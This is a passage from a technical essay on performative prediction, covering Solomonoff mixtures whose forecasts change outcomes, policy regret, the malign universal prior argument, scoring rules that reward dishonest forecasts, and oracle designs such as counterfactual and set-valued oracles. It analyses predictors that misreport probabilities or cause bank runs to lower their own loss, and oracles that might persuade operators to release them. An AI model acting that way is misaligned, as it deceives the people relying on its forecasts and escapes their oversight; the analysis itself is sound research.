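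A different mixture avoids the difficulty by using hypotheses that take the announcements as given and assign probabilities only to the outcomes. Their weights then depend only on how well they predicted outcomes. This mixture dominates each of its hypotheses whatever the announcements are, so the proof of Solomonoff's theorem works for the outcomes, even when they react randomly to the announcements. Hutter used such a mixture in AIXI, his idealised agent that chooses actions for their expected reward, and Wyeth and Hutter think the technical trouble with the joint record justifies his choice. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also notes that a joint mixture can interact with an environment from its own class and still produce a history outside it, and turns instead to mixtures that contain themselves, which are discussed later. Hutter's mixture fixes the learning problem,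 but it only gives the probabilities of outcomes for each possible announcement, and someone else still has to choose which announcement to make.

### Published forecasts and the mountain road

If M's data contain only outcomes, M gives a single number each time and people hear it. The source of the data now consults M, because the chance of the event is r(p) and p is M's forecast. No program can compute p, so the source need not be computable and Solomonoff's theorem no longer applies. The regret bound does still apply, since its proof assumes nothing about where the data come from. (M is the normalised version from here on.)

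In CONTRARY, the regret bound alone determines the long-run outcome. The drivers always produce an outcome that M gave a probability of at most 1/2, so M loses at least n bits in n days. One of M's hypotheses, with weight w, is a fair coin, which loses exactly n bits in n days, so the regret bound limits M's loss to at most n + log₂(1/w) bits.

M's losses in excess of one bit a day therefore total at most log₂(1/w) over the whole future. This daily excess must shrink towards zero, so M's probability for the actual outcome tends to 1/2. If w = 2⁻¹⁰, for example, the total excess is at most 10 bits. Each day on which M gives the actual outcome a probability below 0.4 adds at least 0.32 bits, so there can be at most 31 such days.

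In the long run, the road is jammed on half of all days. If it were jammed on 60% of them, a coin with probability 0.6 would lose only 0.97 bits a day on average. M's total loss can exceed the coin's by no more than a constant, so M would eventually have lost fewer than n bits in n days, which is impossible. M's forecasts of about one half therefore match the long-run frequency of jams, although none of them is self-consistent. Any driver who hears the radio could predict the road perfectly by expecting whichever outcome the forecast makes less likely. M's data don't include the broadcasts, and no hypothesis in its class can reconstruct them well enough to do the same. If one could, M's total loss would have to stay close to that hypothesis's very small loss, but M loses at least n bits in n days.

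The drivers' behaviour illustrates Putnam's diagonal argument. As Sterkenburg presents it in *Solomonoff Induction*, the argument starts with any computable predictor and builds a sequence by always choosing a symbol that the predictor gives a probability of at most one half. The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor never learns it. When the predictor is M, the sequence is uncomputable, so M's failure to learn it does not contradict any theorem.

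M's loss approaches one bit a day, the lowest possible for any predictor in CONTRARY. Someone who saw only the scores might conclude that M was minimising its error.

### DRIFT and RUN

DRIFT shows that this conclusion would be wrong. If M's forecasts for the public appeals settled at 0.8, those appeals would succeed with probability 0.68, and M would lose an average of 0.96 bits per appeal. A hypothesis that always gives 0.68 would lose an average of 0.90 bits. M's regret against that hypothesis would grow without limit, which would violate the bound. The same argument rules out M's forecasts settling at any value except 0.5, the self-consistent forecast.

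The bound doesn't show that M's forecasts converge at all, so to study their path, we can use a simpler stand-in whose forecasts we can calculate. This is a mixture of coins with every possible bias, all equally weighted at the start. Its forecast closely follows the success rate so far. If the forecast is 0.8, appeals succeed 68% of the time, so the forecast gradually falls. Once it reaches 0.68, they succeed about 61% of the time, so it keeps falling towards 0.5.

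This makes the forecasts worse by the usual scores. A forecast of 0.8 has an expected squared error of 0.23 and an expected log loss of 0.96 bits, while for a forecast of 0.5 they are 0.25 and 1 bit. The mixture moves from the incorrect forecast of 0.8 to the correct forecast of 0.5, which a predictor that minimised error wouldn't do.

RUN has two self-consistent forecasts, and a mixture of only two hypotheses is enough to show how one of them wins. Give weight 0.8 to the hypothesis that each bank fails with probability 0.3, and weight 0.2 to the hypothesis that each fails with probability 0.99. The first forecast is

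0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.99 = 0.438.

This forecast is below one half, so depositors stay calm and the first bank fails with probability 0.3. If it survives, the forecast drops to about 0.30, and only an unlucky streak, such as four failures in a row, can raise it above one half. If the first bank fails, the forecast rises to 0.61. Depositors now queue, the next bank fails with probability 0.99, and further failures raise the forecast to 0.80 and then 0.92. Allowing for later reversals, the forecasts settle near 0.99 about 30% of the time and near 0.3 otherwise.

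If the second hypothesis starts with a weight of 0.3 instead of 0.2, the first forecast is 0.507. This is high enough to start a run in the first week, after which the forecasts have about a 96% chance of settling near 0.99. Past data can affect the outcome in the same way as the prior. If the operator hides the original mixture's forecasts for ten weeks, in which three banks fail and seven survive, the odds on the second hypothesis are about one in a trillion by the first publication, and the forecasts will almost certainly stay near 0.3. Prior weights and a few chance events determine which of the two outcomes occurs, and the difference in error between them does not affect the calculation.

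These percentages hold only for the stand-in, but Solomonoff's theorem shows that both endings are possible for M too. If banks failed with probability 0.3 whatever M announced, M's forecasts would converge to 0.3 and so stay below 0.5 from some week onwards. After some finite record, then, M must have a positive chance of staying below 0.5 for ever. In RUN, every finite record has a positive chance of occurring, since a bank is never certain to fail or to survive, and banks fail with probability 0.3 as long as M stays below 0.5. M therefore has a positive chance of settling at 0.3 and, by the same argument, at 0.99. How likely each ending is depends on the choice of universal machine. The theorem also does not rule out a third ending, in which M's forecasts keep crossing the threshold for ever.

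In an example from the online debate that seems to count against this, a mixture ends up making the most reliable prediction, but it does so by moving towards a self-consistent probability. The predictor announces an event, A or B, by drawing it at random from its own probabilities. An announcement of A comes true 99% of the time, and an announcement of B always does. If the predictor is a mixture of coins that learns only from outcomes, it ends up announcing B nearly every time. If p is its probability for B, then B happens with probability p + 0.01(1 − p), which is greater than p unless p is 1. The mixture therefore moves towards 1, the only self-consistent value, just as the one in DRIFT moves towards 0.5.

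So when earlier forecasts helped to produce the data, a preference for hypotheses that fitted the past can look like a preference for some forecasts over others. In these examples, though, it tends to produce self-consistent forecasts, which may or may not have low error.

### Regret and policy regret

M's regret is guaranteed to stay below the same constant in both endings of RUN, whether banks fail 30% or 99% of the time, even though its losses differ by a factor of more than ten. This is because regret compares M with rival predictors only on the sequence that actually occurred. A rival that always forecasts 0.99 would have caused a different sequence, which regret doesn't take into account.

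| Where M settles | M's loss per week | Rival | Rival's loss on the sequence M produced | Rival's loss if depositors had heard it instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.88 bits | always 0.99 | 4.66 bits | 0.08 bits |
| 0.99 | 0.08 bits | always 0.3 | 1.72 bits | 0.88 bits |

When M's forecast settles at 0.3, the rival that always forecasts 0.99 scores very badly, because most banks survive and each survival adds 6.6 bits to its loss. If the rival had published the forecasts instead, its loss would have been less than a tenth of M's.

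Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, identify this problem in a more general setting. A player chooses an action xₜ in each round t, and the loss fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) may depend on every action so far, because the opponent reacts to them. Ordinary regret compares the player's losses with

fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, yₜ),

where y is the rival's sequence of actions. The rival's action replaces the player's in the current round, but the opponent continues to react to what the player did in earlier ones. Arora and colleagues call this a peculiar situation, in which the player "somehow manages to secretly play" the rival's actions. M's regret is more artificial still, because in RUN the rival's forecast would change the outcome of the very week in which it is announced.

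A player can even keep ordinary regret small by making every action equally bad. Suppose the opponent always responds to one particular action by giving every action the maximum loss in the next round. A player who keeps repeating that action suffers the maximum loss from then on, but so does every rival in the comparison, so the player's regret stays small.

The remedy that Arora and colleagues propose is *policy regret*, the player's total loss minus the total

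f₁(y₁) + f₂(y₁, y₂) + … + f_T(y₁, …, y_T)

for the best rival, where T is the number of rounds. This is what the rival would have lost if it had played from the start and the opponent had reacted to it. In RUN, M's policy regret against the rival that always says 0.99 grows by about 0.8 bits a week if M settles at 0.3, or about 800 bits in a thousand weeks. If M settles at 0.99, it doesn't grow in this way. Policy regret thus separates the two endings that ordinary regret treats alike.

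No player can guarantee low policy regret against every opponent. The proof uses an opponent who, like the depositors in RUN, makes the start decisive. The opponent picks an action that the player has a positive probability of choosing in the first round. If the player chooses it, every action loses 1 in every later round. Otherwise, every action loses 0. The player's expected policy regret then grows in proportion to the number of rounds, while the ordinary regret is exactly zero because all actions lose the same amount within any given round.

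An opponent is easier to deal with if it reacts only to the player's last m actions. The player can then repeat each action for a batch of more than m rounds and judge it by its average loss over the batch. After the first few rounds of each batch, the opponent's reaction depends only on the action under trial. Arora and colleagues show that, with a finite list of actions, policy regret over T rounds can be kept to the order of T^(2/3), so the average regret per round falls to zero as T grows.

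The depositors in RUN react only to the current forecast, so a learner of this kind would do well against them. It would try out a list of forecasts, compare the losses and publish 0.99 almost all the time. M does not guarantee low policy regret, but a predictor that does has to cause the bank runs in RUN to keep its own losses low, which is what people feared from oracles in 2011.

*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) goes further and holds that ordinary regret has no natural interpretation when the opponent adapts. This seems too strong for M. Ordinary regret forced M towards one half in CONTRARY and ruled out its forecasts settling anywhere but 0.5 in DRIFT. It just doesn't determine which forecast M makes when several are self-consistent.

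### Hypotheses that have goals

Calculating M does not involve comparing forecasts by their effects, but M's hypotheses are arbitrary programs, and some of them might make that comparison. In a 2016 blog post, Paul Christiano argued that the universal prior, the initial weighting of M's hypotheses, may be "malign" for this reason. LessWrong's *Malign Prior Arguments* lists ten posts from 2018 to 2025 on the argument and its variations.

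Some short programs compute entire simple universes. Intelligent beings might evolve in one of these and work out that people in other universes base important decisions on M. They could then arrange for part of their universe to reproduce exactly the data those people have seen so far. A program that computes the beings' universe and prints that part fits the data perfectly, so it keeps its weight. At a critical moment, the beings switch to different data, chosen to change M's forecast and thereby influence people's decisions. Xu (2020) summarises the core of the argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*: many programs will contain agents with preferences, and these agents will try to influence the prior and succeed.

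In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth (2025) explains why he no longer thinks it absurd that such a roundabout hypothesis could compete with the plain truth. The plain hypothesis has to specify the laws of physics, the starting conditions and the place that the data come from. Specifying the place may take many bits, because nothing built into M favours an instrument on an inhabited planet over, say, the inside of a star. The roundabout hypothesis needs fewer bits for this, because the beings imitate only data that somebody uses to make decisions. If it is ten bits shorter overall, it starts with about a thousand times the weight of the plain hypothesis.

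If such a hypothesis did carry most of the weight, M's forecast would be close to a number the beings had picked for its effects. This threatens the idea that a forecast from a predictor without goals can't serve a goal. It doesn't make M an error-minimising predictor, because M would still only be multiplying, rescaling and averaging, and the beings' purposes need not include accurate forecasts.

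The regret bound limits the total damage that the beings' false data can do to M's score, and a commenter on Wyeth's post relied on bounds like this as a defence. Another replied that they are asymptotic or average results and useless for the purpose, because a hypothesis with goals can wait as long as it likes before making the false prediction that serves them, or make false predictions about options that nobody is likely to choose. The regret bound holds for every sequence at every length, so it is neither asymptotic nor an average. But the reply is right about timing, because a limit on total loss doesn't stop the losses from falling on the most important days. It is also right about options that nobody chooses, since no outcome ever exposes the error, just as no outcome corrects M's table for announcements that the operator never makes.

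The defence is weaker still when M's forecasts affect the data. Suppose that a hypothesis with goals has weight 0.4, the hypothesis that banks fail with probability 0.3 has the other 0.6, and the two have agreed so far. The first now switches to predicting failure with probability 0.99. If M's forecast couldn't affect the outcome, the probability of failure would still be 0.3, so the bank would probably survive and the first hypothesis's weight would fall to about 0.01. In RUN, M's new forecast of 0.576 causes depositors to queue, the bank almost certainly fails, and the first hypothesis's weight rises to 0.69. The regret bound still holds, but it compares M with the other hypotheses on a sequence that the first one helped to produce.

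Other replies question whether such hypotheses would have much weight. According to Wyeth, the beings' universe would have to be simple and produce intelligent life fairly early, because pointing to a very late moment takes extra bits. The beings would have to care a great deal about influencing other universes and have enough computing power to simulate them. They may also have to coordinate with rivals in other universes who have the same idea. Even if all this holds, their hypothesis has no overwhelming advantage at the start and loses weight as critical moments pass without interference. Wyeth guesses that the universal prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'", although he accepts that M gives the possibility more weight than we would.

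The blogger nostalgebraist (2024), in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, wrote that the argument had never made sense. One objection in the comments is that the beings must understand M well enough to control its forecasts, using far less computing power than it would take to run M. The reply there was that such gaps are common, because algorithms for the same problem often differ enormously in efficiency. That seems fair in general, but M is uncomputable, so beings in a computable universe could only work from approximations to it.

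Matolcsi (2024) thinks that the argument doesn't need Solomonoff induction and that its force comes from a more general version (*"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*). In a comment on *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, Christiano later called his original post "pretty unclear" and offered a more concrete story in its place.

Nobody has shown whether hypotheses of this kind carry a large share of M's weight. Finding out would require comparing the lengths of programs that nobody can write down, and the choice of universal machine can shift that comparison by any number of bits.

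## A predictor that chooses its forecast to minimise expected error

M can give the probability of an event after each possible announcement, but someone else has to decide which number to announce. An error-minimising predictor makes that decision itself, by announcing the p with the smallest expected loss,

r(p) · loss(p, 1) + (1 − r(p)) · loss(p, 0),

where loss(p, 1) is the penalty for having announced p if the event happens, and loss(p, 0) the penalty if it doesn't. In machine learning, a forecast that influences what it forecasts is *performative*, and the forecast that this rule selects is *performatively optimal*.

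### What the rule announces

In RUN, the predictor announces 0.99 rather than 0.3 because a nearly certain failure gives the lower expected error. The rule does not favour failure as such. If a calm week carried a risk of only 0.005, announcing 0.005 would give an expected squared error of about 0.005, so the predictor would announce that instead and the bank would almost certainly survive.

In DRIFT, where r(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p, the expected squared error works out as

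0.2 + 0.2p − 0.2p².

This expected error is largest, at 0.25, when p = 0.5, the only correct forecast. It is smallest, at 0.20, when p is 0 or 1. The predictor therefore announces either 0 or 1 (the rule doesn't determine which), and the appeal then succeeds with probability 0.2 or 0.8 respectively. Minimising expected error thus leads the predictor to claim a certainty that doesn't exist, whereas M's forecasts can settle only at 0.5. Under log loss, a false claim of certainty risks an infinite penalty, so the predictor announces a less extreme forecast of about 0.84 or 0.16, which makes the chance of success about 0.70 or 0.30.

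In CONTRARY, both scores are lowest when the forecast is exactly 0.5. Every driver who hears that forecast takes the valley route, so the mountain road is clear every day and the forecast is always off by 0.5. Under M's forecasts, the mountain road jams on half of all days.

To apply the rule, the predictor has to know r(p) for every p, including forecasts it will never make. Economists have faced the same problem with public predictions. In *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, Palacio-Vera (2023) recounts how Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Simon, proved in 1954 that a correct public prediction exists whenever the public's reaction is continuous and bounded. But he points out that to find this prediction, forecasters would have to know every equation of the economy, including how far the public believes them, so they might never succeed.

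### Why honesty stops being the best policy

A scoring rule is strictly proper if only the honest forecast gets the best expected score when forecasts don't affect the outcome. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) show that this guarantee can fail when forecasts do affect the outcome. A reaction function describes how the outcome's probability depends on the forecast. For any strictly proper rule and any forecast strictly between 0 and 1, there is a reaction function under which that forecast is the only correct one, but some incorrect forecast has a better expected score.

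The proof starts from r(p) = p, where every forecast comes true. Correct forecasts don't all score equally well: under squared error, a correct 0.5 has an expected loss of 0.25 and a correct 0.9 a loss of 0.09. Now pull the reaction slightly towards some chosen value p\*:

r(p) = (1 − α)p + αp\*.

For any α above zero, p\* is the only correct forecast. But a tiny α hardly changes the expected scores, so a forecast that scores better than p\* when α is zero still does. DRIFT is a reaction of this kind, with p\* = 0.5 and α = 0.4.

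One might hope that such cases are rare. Oesterheld and colleagues prove the opposite for smooth reactions: if chance picks the reaction function from a suitably spread-out distribution, then with probability 1 no correct forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is optimal. Elementary calculus shows why. At an optimum between 0 and 1 under squared error,

p − r(p) = r′(p) · (p − ½),

where r′(p) is the slope of the reaction. The left side is the forecast's inaccuracy. It can be zero only if the reaction is flat at p or p is exactly one half, and either would be a coincidence. RUN has the first coincidence, since its reaction is flat everywhere except at the threshold, which is why the predictor's forecast there is harmful but honest. DRIFT has the second one, and it doesn't help, because the equation also holds where the error is largest.

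Oesterheld and colleagues have their own bank run, with a smooth reaction, in which a newspaper's AI publishes the probability of a run. The reaction function is

r(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9),

so 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all correct forecasts. Under squared error, the correct forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 both have an expected loss of 0.09. A forecast of 1 produces a run with probability 0.946 and has an expected loss of only 0.054, the lowest available. The predictor thus causes the run and exaggerates its likelihood as well.

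In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) had already found that proper scoring rules can reward experts for manipulating a yes-or-no event. He also constructed a simple class of scoring rules that discourages manipulation in a model that includes audits. Oesterheld and colleagues remark that his analysis covers only particular forms of the reaction to the forecast.

### How inaccurate the forecasts can be

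The inaccuracy is small when the forecast has little influence. Oesterheld and colleagues prove bounds which imply that, if L is the steepest slope of the reaction function, the optimal forecast of a single event differs from the true probability by at most L/2 under squared error and about 0.22L under log loss. Their own figures are larger by a factor of √2 because they measure distance over both outcomes together. In DRIFT, L is 0.6, so the bounds are 0.30 and about 0.13, and the actual gaps are 0.20 and about 0.13. If L were 0.1, the gap under squared error could not exceed 0.05.

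A nearly accurate forecast can still be far from the one an honest forecaster would have made. When L is below 1, only one forecast is correct, and the distance from it can be 1/(1 − L) times the inaccuracy. In simulations with linear reactions, the largest inaccuracy matched the bounds up to a slope of 0.5 and then fell, because at slopes near 1 almost any forecast nearly comes true.

Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts over five possible outcomes, with 948 randomly generated linear reactions. The distance between the optimal forecast and the true distribution averaged 0.10 and was above 0.138 in a quarter of the cases. The appendix to *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* reports that inaccuracy was more closely correlated with how uneven the correct forecast was (0.41) than with the strength of the reaction (0.31). These are toy reactions,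 so the figures are weak evidence of how large the errors would be in a real market.

Could a better scoring rule close the gap? For a single event, every smooth, strictly proper rule comes from a convex curve G(p), which gives the expected score of a correct forecast p. At an optimum between 0 and 1, the inaccuracy is

p − r(p) = r′(p) · G′(p)/G″(p),

so the designer needs a curve whose slope G′ is small compared with its curvature G″. An exponential does this everywhere. With G(p) = e^(60p), the ratio is 1/60, and the predictor in DRIFT announces 0.525, which creates a chance of 0.515. By making the exponent larger, the designer can bring the gap as close to zero as desired.

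But this curve makes the stakes very uneven, penalising the same misreport about 22,000 times as heavily when the true probability is 2/3 as when it is 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with a comparable guarantee has this defect, and they doubt that anyone could train a system or pay an expert with such a rule. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the guaranteed gap arbitrarily small.

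Even a scoring rule that ensured perfect honesty would rank the correct forecasts against each other. Because G is convex, the best-scoring one is always the highest or the lowest. In RUN, the curve e^(60p) favours 0.99 and its mirror image e^(−60p) favours 0.3. A designer can therefore protect the bank through the choice of rule only if they already know that the low forecast is the one to encourage.

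### Organisms that act to reduce surprise

According to active inference, living things reduce prediction error partly by acting. They have an internal model of what they will sense and, as *Immunoceptive inference* describes, can act on the world to make it match this model. A well-known objection is that such an organism should find a dark room and stay there, since nothing surprising happens in one. The book review *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* quotes a recent version of this objection by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith.

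The standard reply is that surprise is relative to a model, which *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* states formally. Evolution and learning have led people to expect not to be starved or dehydrated, so a long stay in a dark room would surprise a person very much. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* observes that it might not surprise a bat.

This answers the objection by counting preferences as expectations, but those preferences then explain most of the behaviour. The error-minimising predictor's loss includes no such expectations and depends only on the forecast and the outcome, so the objection applies to this predictor in full. It scores as well when a bank is certain to fail as when the bank is certain to survive.

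### Scoring only the inaccuracy

The predictor's interest in making events certain comes from the variance term in its expected squared error, r(p)(1 − r(p)). One remedy is to subtract the variance from the score. A single outcome doesn't reveal it, but several outcomes under the same forecast provide an estimate. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, give a formula. If the predictor announces p for n similar, independent banks and a fraction m of them fail, the penalty

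(m − p)² − m(1 − m)/(n − 1)

is on average exactly the other term, (p − r(p))², for any n of at least 2. For example, a forecast of 0.3 for ten banks, three of which fail, has a penalty of −0.023. Positive penalties in other weeks bring the average to zero.

Under this penalty, the predictor announces 0.5 in DRIFT, as an honest forecaster would. In RUN, forecasts of 0.3 and 0.99 both have an expected penalty of zero. The penalty therefore no longer favours the forecast that ruins the bank, but some further rule must break the tie.

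Boeken and colleagues also consider asking for *conditional* forecasts, such as the probability that the bank fails if depositors queue and the probability that it fails if they don't. In RUN these are 0.99 and 0.3 whatever the predictor announces, because the announcement affects the bank only through the depositors. Correct conditional forecasts exist even in CONTRARY, where the mountain road jams if everybody takes it and stays clear if nobody does.

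When a predictor gives a forecast for each of several conditions, only one condition comes about, and the outcome tests only the forecast for that one. In an example that Boeken and colleagues adapt from earlier work, a decision-maker takes whichever of two actions has the higher forecast chance of success. The true chances are 0.5 and 0.25. If the predictor reports both chances accurately, the decision-maker takes the better action, and the predictor's expected squared error is 0.25. If it reports 0.2 instead of 0.5, the decision-maker takes the worse action, so the expected error falls to about 0.19 and the false forecast is never tested.

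Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary proper scoring rules cannot prevent such misreporting in general. A scoring rule can prevent it if the predictor's reward is the decision-maker's own payoff, perhaps with a small bonus for accuracy. This gives the predictor a reason to recommend the better action, but also a goal other than accurate prediction, which people who wanted a mere predictor were trying to avoid.

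### Scoring forecasts that nobody reads

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a *counterfactual oracle*, whose score cannot depend on the effects of its answers. With some small probability, a mechanism hides the answer from everybody, and an automatic system later scores it against the outcome using a proper scoring rule. Otherwise, the oracle receives a reward of zero, and the operators shut it down before they read the answer. The answer therefore affects the oracle's reward only when nobody reads it, so the best answer is the probability of the event given that nobody reads the forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke designed this for a worst case, a superintelligent oracle that could persuade people to release it from confinement.

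Suppose banks in RUN fail with probability 0.3 in weeks without a forecast. The counterfactual oracle announces 0.3, depositors stay calm, and the forecast is correct, but only by coincidence, as the other tests show. If a public appeal in DRIFT succeeds with probability 0.4 when nobody hears a forecast, the oracle announces 0.4, which raises the probability to 0.44. If the mountain road jams on 30% of days without a radio forecast, the oracle announces 0.3 and everybody gets stuck.

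Armstrong and O'Rourke saw the same thing in an experiment. They trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. These profits ranged from 0 to 25 when nobody read the forecast. When people did read it, the profit became 70% of that amount plus 60% of the forecast. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones. For a company that would have earned 6, the trained network predicts 6, and the company earns 7.8 if that forecast is published. The correct public forecast is 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5, but the network learned only from cases where nobody read its forecast.

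The design also requires that the automatic system can measure the answer, so a question about whether a medical treatment works is useful only if somebody tests the treatment when the oracle's answer stays hidden. The operators also must not respond to a hidden answer by asking a second oracle, because the first oracle could predict this, and its forecast would then describe a world in which people had read the second oracle's answer.

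Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, can pick only from a short list of answers that the operators consider safe. This is meant to keep the oracle from writing something manipulative, but it doesn't prevent self-fulfilling forecasts. If the list for RUN contains only 0.3 and 0.99, the oracle still does best by choosing 0.99. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against using this design when naming an unlikely outcome could make that outcome likely.

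A simpler approach is to leave out the hidden trials and ask the predictor what would happen if it gave no forecast. Then no outcome ever tests the answer, because every answer reaches its readers. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, also points out that the premise that no forecast was given is false for anyone who has read the answer. If the event depends on what readers believe, the forecast describes conditions that no longer hold once they have read it. The same objection applies to the counterfactual oracle.

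### Reporting a set of probabilities

Heitzig accepts that forecasts influence events, since people consult a forecaster to act on the answer. He worries that a predictor may have several self-consistent forecasts to choose from, and that a capable system could use this choice for its own purposes. He proposes that the predictor report a set of probabilities, fixed by a rule that leaves it no choice.

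Let f(C) be the probability of the event after the predictor has announced the set C, and let f(∅) be the probability if it declines to answer. When C contains a single number p, f(C) is just r(p). A reader who hears C might narrow it down to a smaller set and act on that. Heitzig therefore requires C to contain every probability that such a narrowing could bring about, and nothing else:

C = { f(C′) : C′ is a subset of C }.

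More than one set may satisfy this condition, but one of them is always contained in all the others. This follows from the Knaster–Tarski theorem, which applies because enlarging C gives it more subsets and so can only add to the right-hand side. The predictor outputs this smallest set. In simple cases, we can find it by starting from the empty set, collecting f(C′) for every subset C′ of the current set, and repeating until nothing new appears.

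Take RUN with f(∅) = 0.3. The first step gives the set {0.3}. The second adds nothing, because announcing 0.3 leaves the probability at 0.3. The predictor reports 0.3 alone, and the depositors stay calm. (RUN's reaction jumps at one half, and one of Heitzig's later theorems requires a continuous reaction, but the existence of a smallest set does not.)

The method does not inherently protect banks. Suppose that a refusal to forecast alarms some depositors, so that f(∅) = 0.6. Announcing 0.6 would start a run, so the method adds 0.99 to the set. If depositors also queue when they hear both numbers, the search ends at {0.6, 0.99}, and announcing this set causes the run.

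DRIFT is easier to analyse if the predictor may report only intervals. Heitzig shows that the interval then runs from f(∅) to the value reached by applying r repeatedly, under two conditions. The reaction to single numbers must be continuous and never fall as they rise, and the reaction to a range of values must never lie outside the reactions to its individual members. With f(∅) = 0.4, the successive values are 0.44, 0.464 and so on towards 0.5, so the predictor reports the interval from 0.4, the counterfactual oracle's answer, to 0.5, the correct public forecast. In CONTRARY, the interval must contain both 0 and 1, so the predictor reports everything from 0 to 1. This is correct but useless to drivers, whereas any single number would be wrong.

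The smallest set can leave out correct forecasts. In Heitzig's example, a founder asks how likely her start-up is to succeed. The probability is 0.4 if she gets no answer, but forecasts of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would each come true if announced. The smallest set contains 0.1 but not 0.8 or 0.9, because a search that starts from 0.4 moves downwards and never reaches them. Heitzig also offers an "even-handed" variant, which must include every number that would come true if announced. In the example, this gives the whole range from 0.1 to 0.9.

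In RUN, the even-handed variant would add 0.99 to the report. If depositors queue whenever a report contains a high number, this variant causes a bank failure that reporting the smallest set would have avoided. Heitzig describes the choice between the two as a real modelling decision. He seems right that both take the decision away from the predictor, but the designers then make it, and their choice can affect what happens as much as the predictor's would.

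Estimating f is also difficult, and Heitzig lists it among his open questions. The predictor needs f for every set the search considers, but it observes an outcome only for the set it announces. Heitzig suggests training a network to estimate f and using a separate search to choose the set. The network then has no incentive to steer the search, as long as its training never rewards it for which set the search selects. He offers this design as a possible addition to Scientist AI, a research programme on predictors without goals.

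## Time-bounded approximations and whether they can model themselves

In 2011, Karl proposed a program that someone could run, which rules out M itself. A computable approximation has to set limits. The simplest one runs every program of up to l bits on the data so far, allowing each one t steps to print a probability for the next symbol. It ignores programs that print nothing in time and averages the other probabilities, starting from weights of 2^(−length) and updating them by Bayes' rule. This *bounded mixture* has a finite hypothesis class, so a computer can work out its forecasts exactly.

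### Running costs

There are roughly 2^l programs of up to l bits, so each forecast takes about 2^l · t steps. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* gives the same figure for a bounded version of AIXI. If l is 100 and t is a million, one forecast takes about 10³⁶ steps, and a computer doing 10¹⁸ steps a second would need tens of billions of years to make it.

Giving every program the same time is wasteful, because long programs start with tiny weights. Levin search gives each program a share of the time proportional to 2^(−length). *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* describes a version that works in phases. In phase i, each program shorter than i bits runs for 2^(i − length) steps. In phase 20, a 10-bit program gets 1,024 steps and a 15-bit program gets 32, and each new phase doubles both allowances. According to *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined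 Problems* (2017), the search is slower than the fastest program that solves the problem by a factor of 2^(length of that program). This factor doesn't grow with the size of the problem, but it is about a million for a 20-bit program.

Levin search needs a way to check candidate solutions, so it suits tasks like factoring, where checking is easy. A forecaster can check whether a program reproduces the past, but not whether its next symbol is right, so the allocation of time among programs has to become a set of weights on those programs.

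Jürgen Schmidhuber's *speed prior* gives low probability to strings that take long to compute. He motivates it in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* by supposing that some process computes our universe, so that observers most likely live in the versions that are quickest to compute. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016) show in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* that the speed prior gives a program a weight of about 2^(−2 · length)/time, where time is the number of steps it needs to print the data. They also propose a variant with weight 2^(−length)/time.

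M gives a 10-bit program that needs a million steps 1,024 times as much weight as a 20-bit program that needs a thousand. In the variant, the shorter program's longer running time reduces this ratio to 1.02. Schmidhuber's prior counts length twice, so the ratio there is about 1,049.

Dominance holds for these weights too. If a program p prints the sequence, the variant's total log loss is at most

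length of p + log₂(time p needs).

For a 100-bit program that needs n² steps to print n symbols, the bound after a million symbols is 140 bits, compared with 100 for M. The 140-bit bound keeps growing with more symbols, but only logarithmically. Filan and colleagues prove a similar bound for random processes, provided that a program can estimate their probabilities in *polynomial time*, meaning in at most some fixed power of the sequence's length in steps. For Schmidhuber's own prior, they could prove such a bound only for deterministic sequences.

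The variant has the stronger guarantee but takes far more computation. Suppose both priors give the data a probability of 2⁻¹⁰, and we want to compute that probability to within 10%. For Schmidhuber's prior, 14 phases of the search are enough, or about 426,000 steps. For the variant, the method that Filan and colleagues describe takes 20,480 phases, and the number of steps has more than 6,000 digits. It needs so many because there are so many long programs that run quickly that their small weights could still add up to a significant amount. In the worst case, the number of steps grows exponentially with the length of the data for Schmidhuber's prior and doubly exponentially for the variant.

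*A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* fixes the length of the programs and caps their steps so that the calculation finishes in polynomial time. According to the paper, the resulting approximation is not guaranteed to converge to the speed prior.

### Putnam's theorem and the mountain road

A time-bounded approximation is computable whatever limits its designer chooses, so Putnam's diagonal argument applies to it. Let P be any computable predictor of binary sequences, and let D be the sequence whose next symbol is always the one P considers less likely, or 0 if there is a tie. A program can produce D by running P at every step, and P loses at least one bit on each symbol. A rival predictor Q also runs P but gives probability 1 to each symbol of D, so it loses nothing. P's regret against Q is therefore at least n bits after n symbols,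 so no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence.

D can look simple. The earlier predictor has two hypotheses, under which each symbol is a 1 with probability 0.9 or 0.5. Its first forecast for a 1 is 0.7, so D begins with a 0. The next forecasts are 0.57 and 0.52, and all later ones stay above 0.5, so D consists entirely of 0s. The predictor loses 1.74 bits on the first symbol, 1.21 on the second, and more than one bit on every later symbol.

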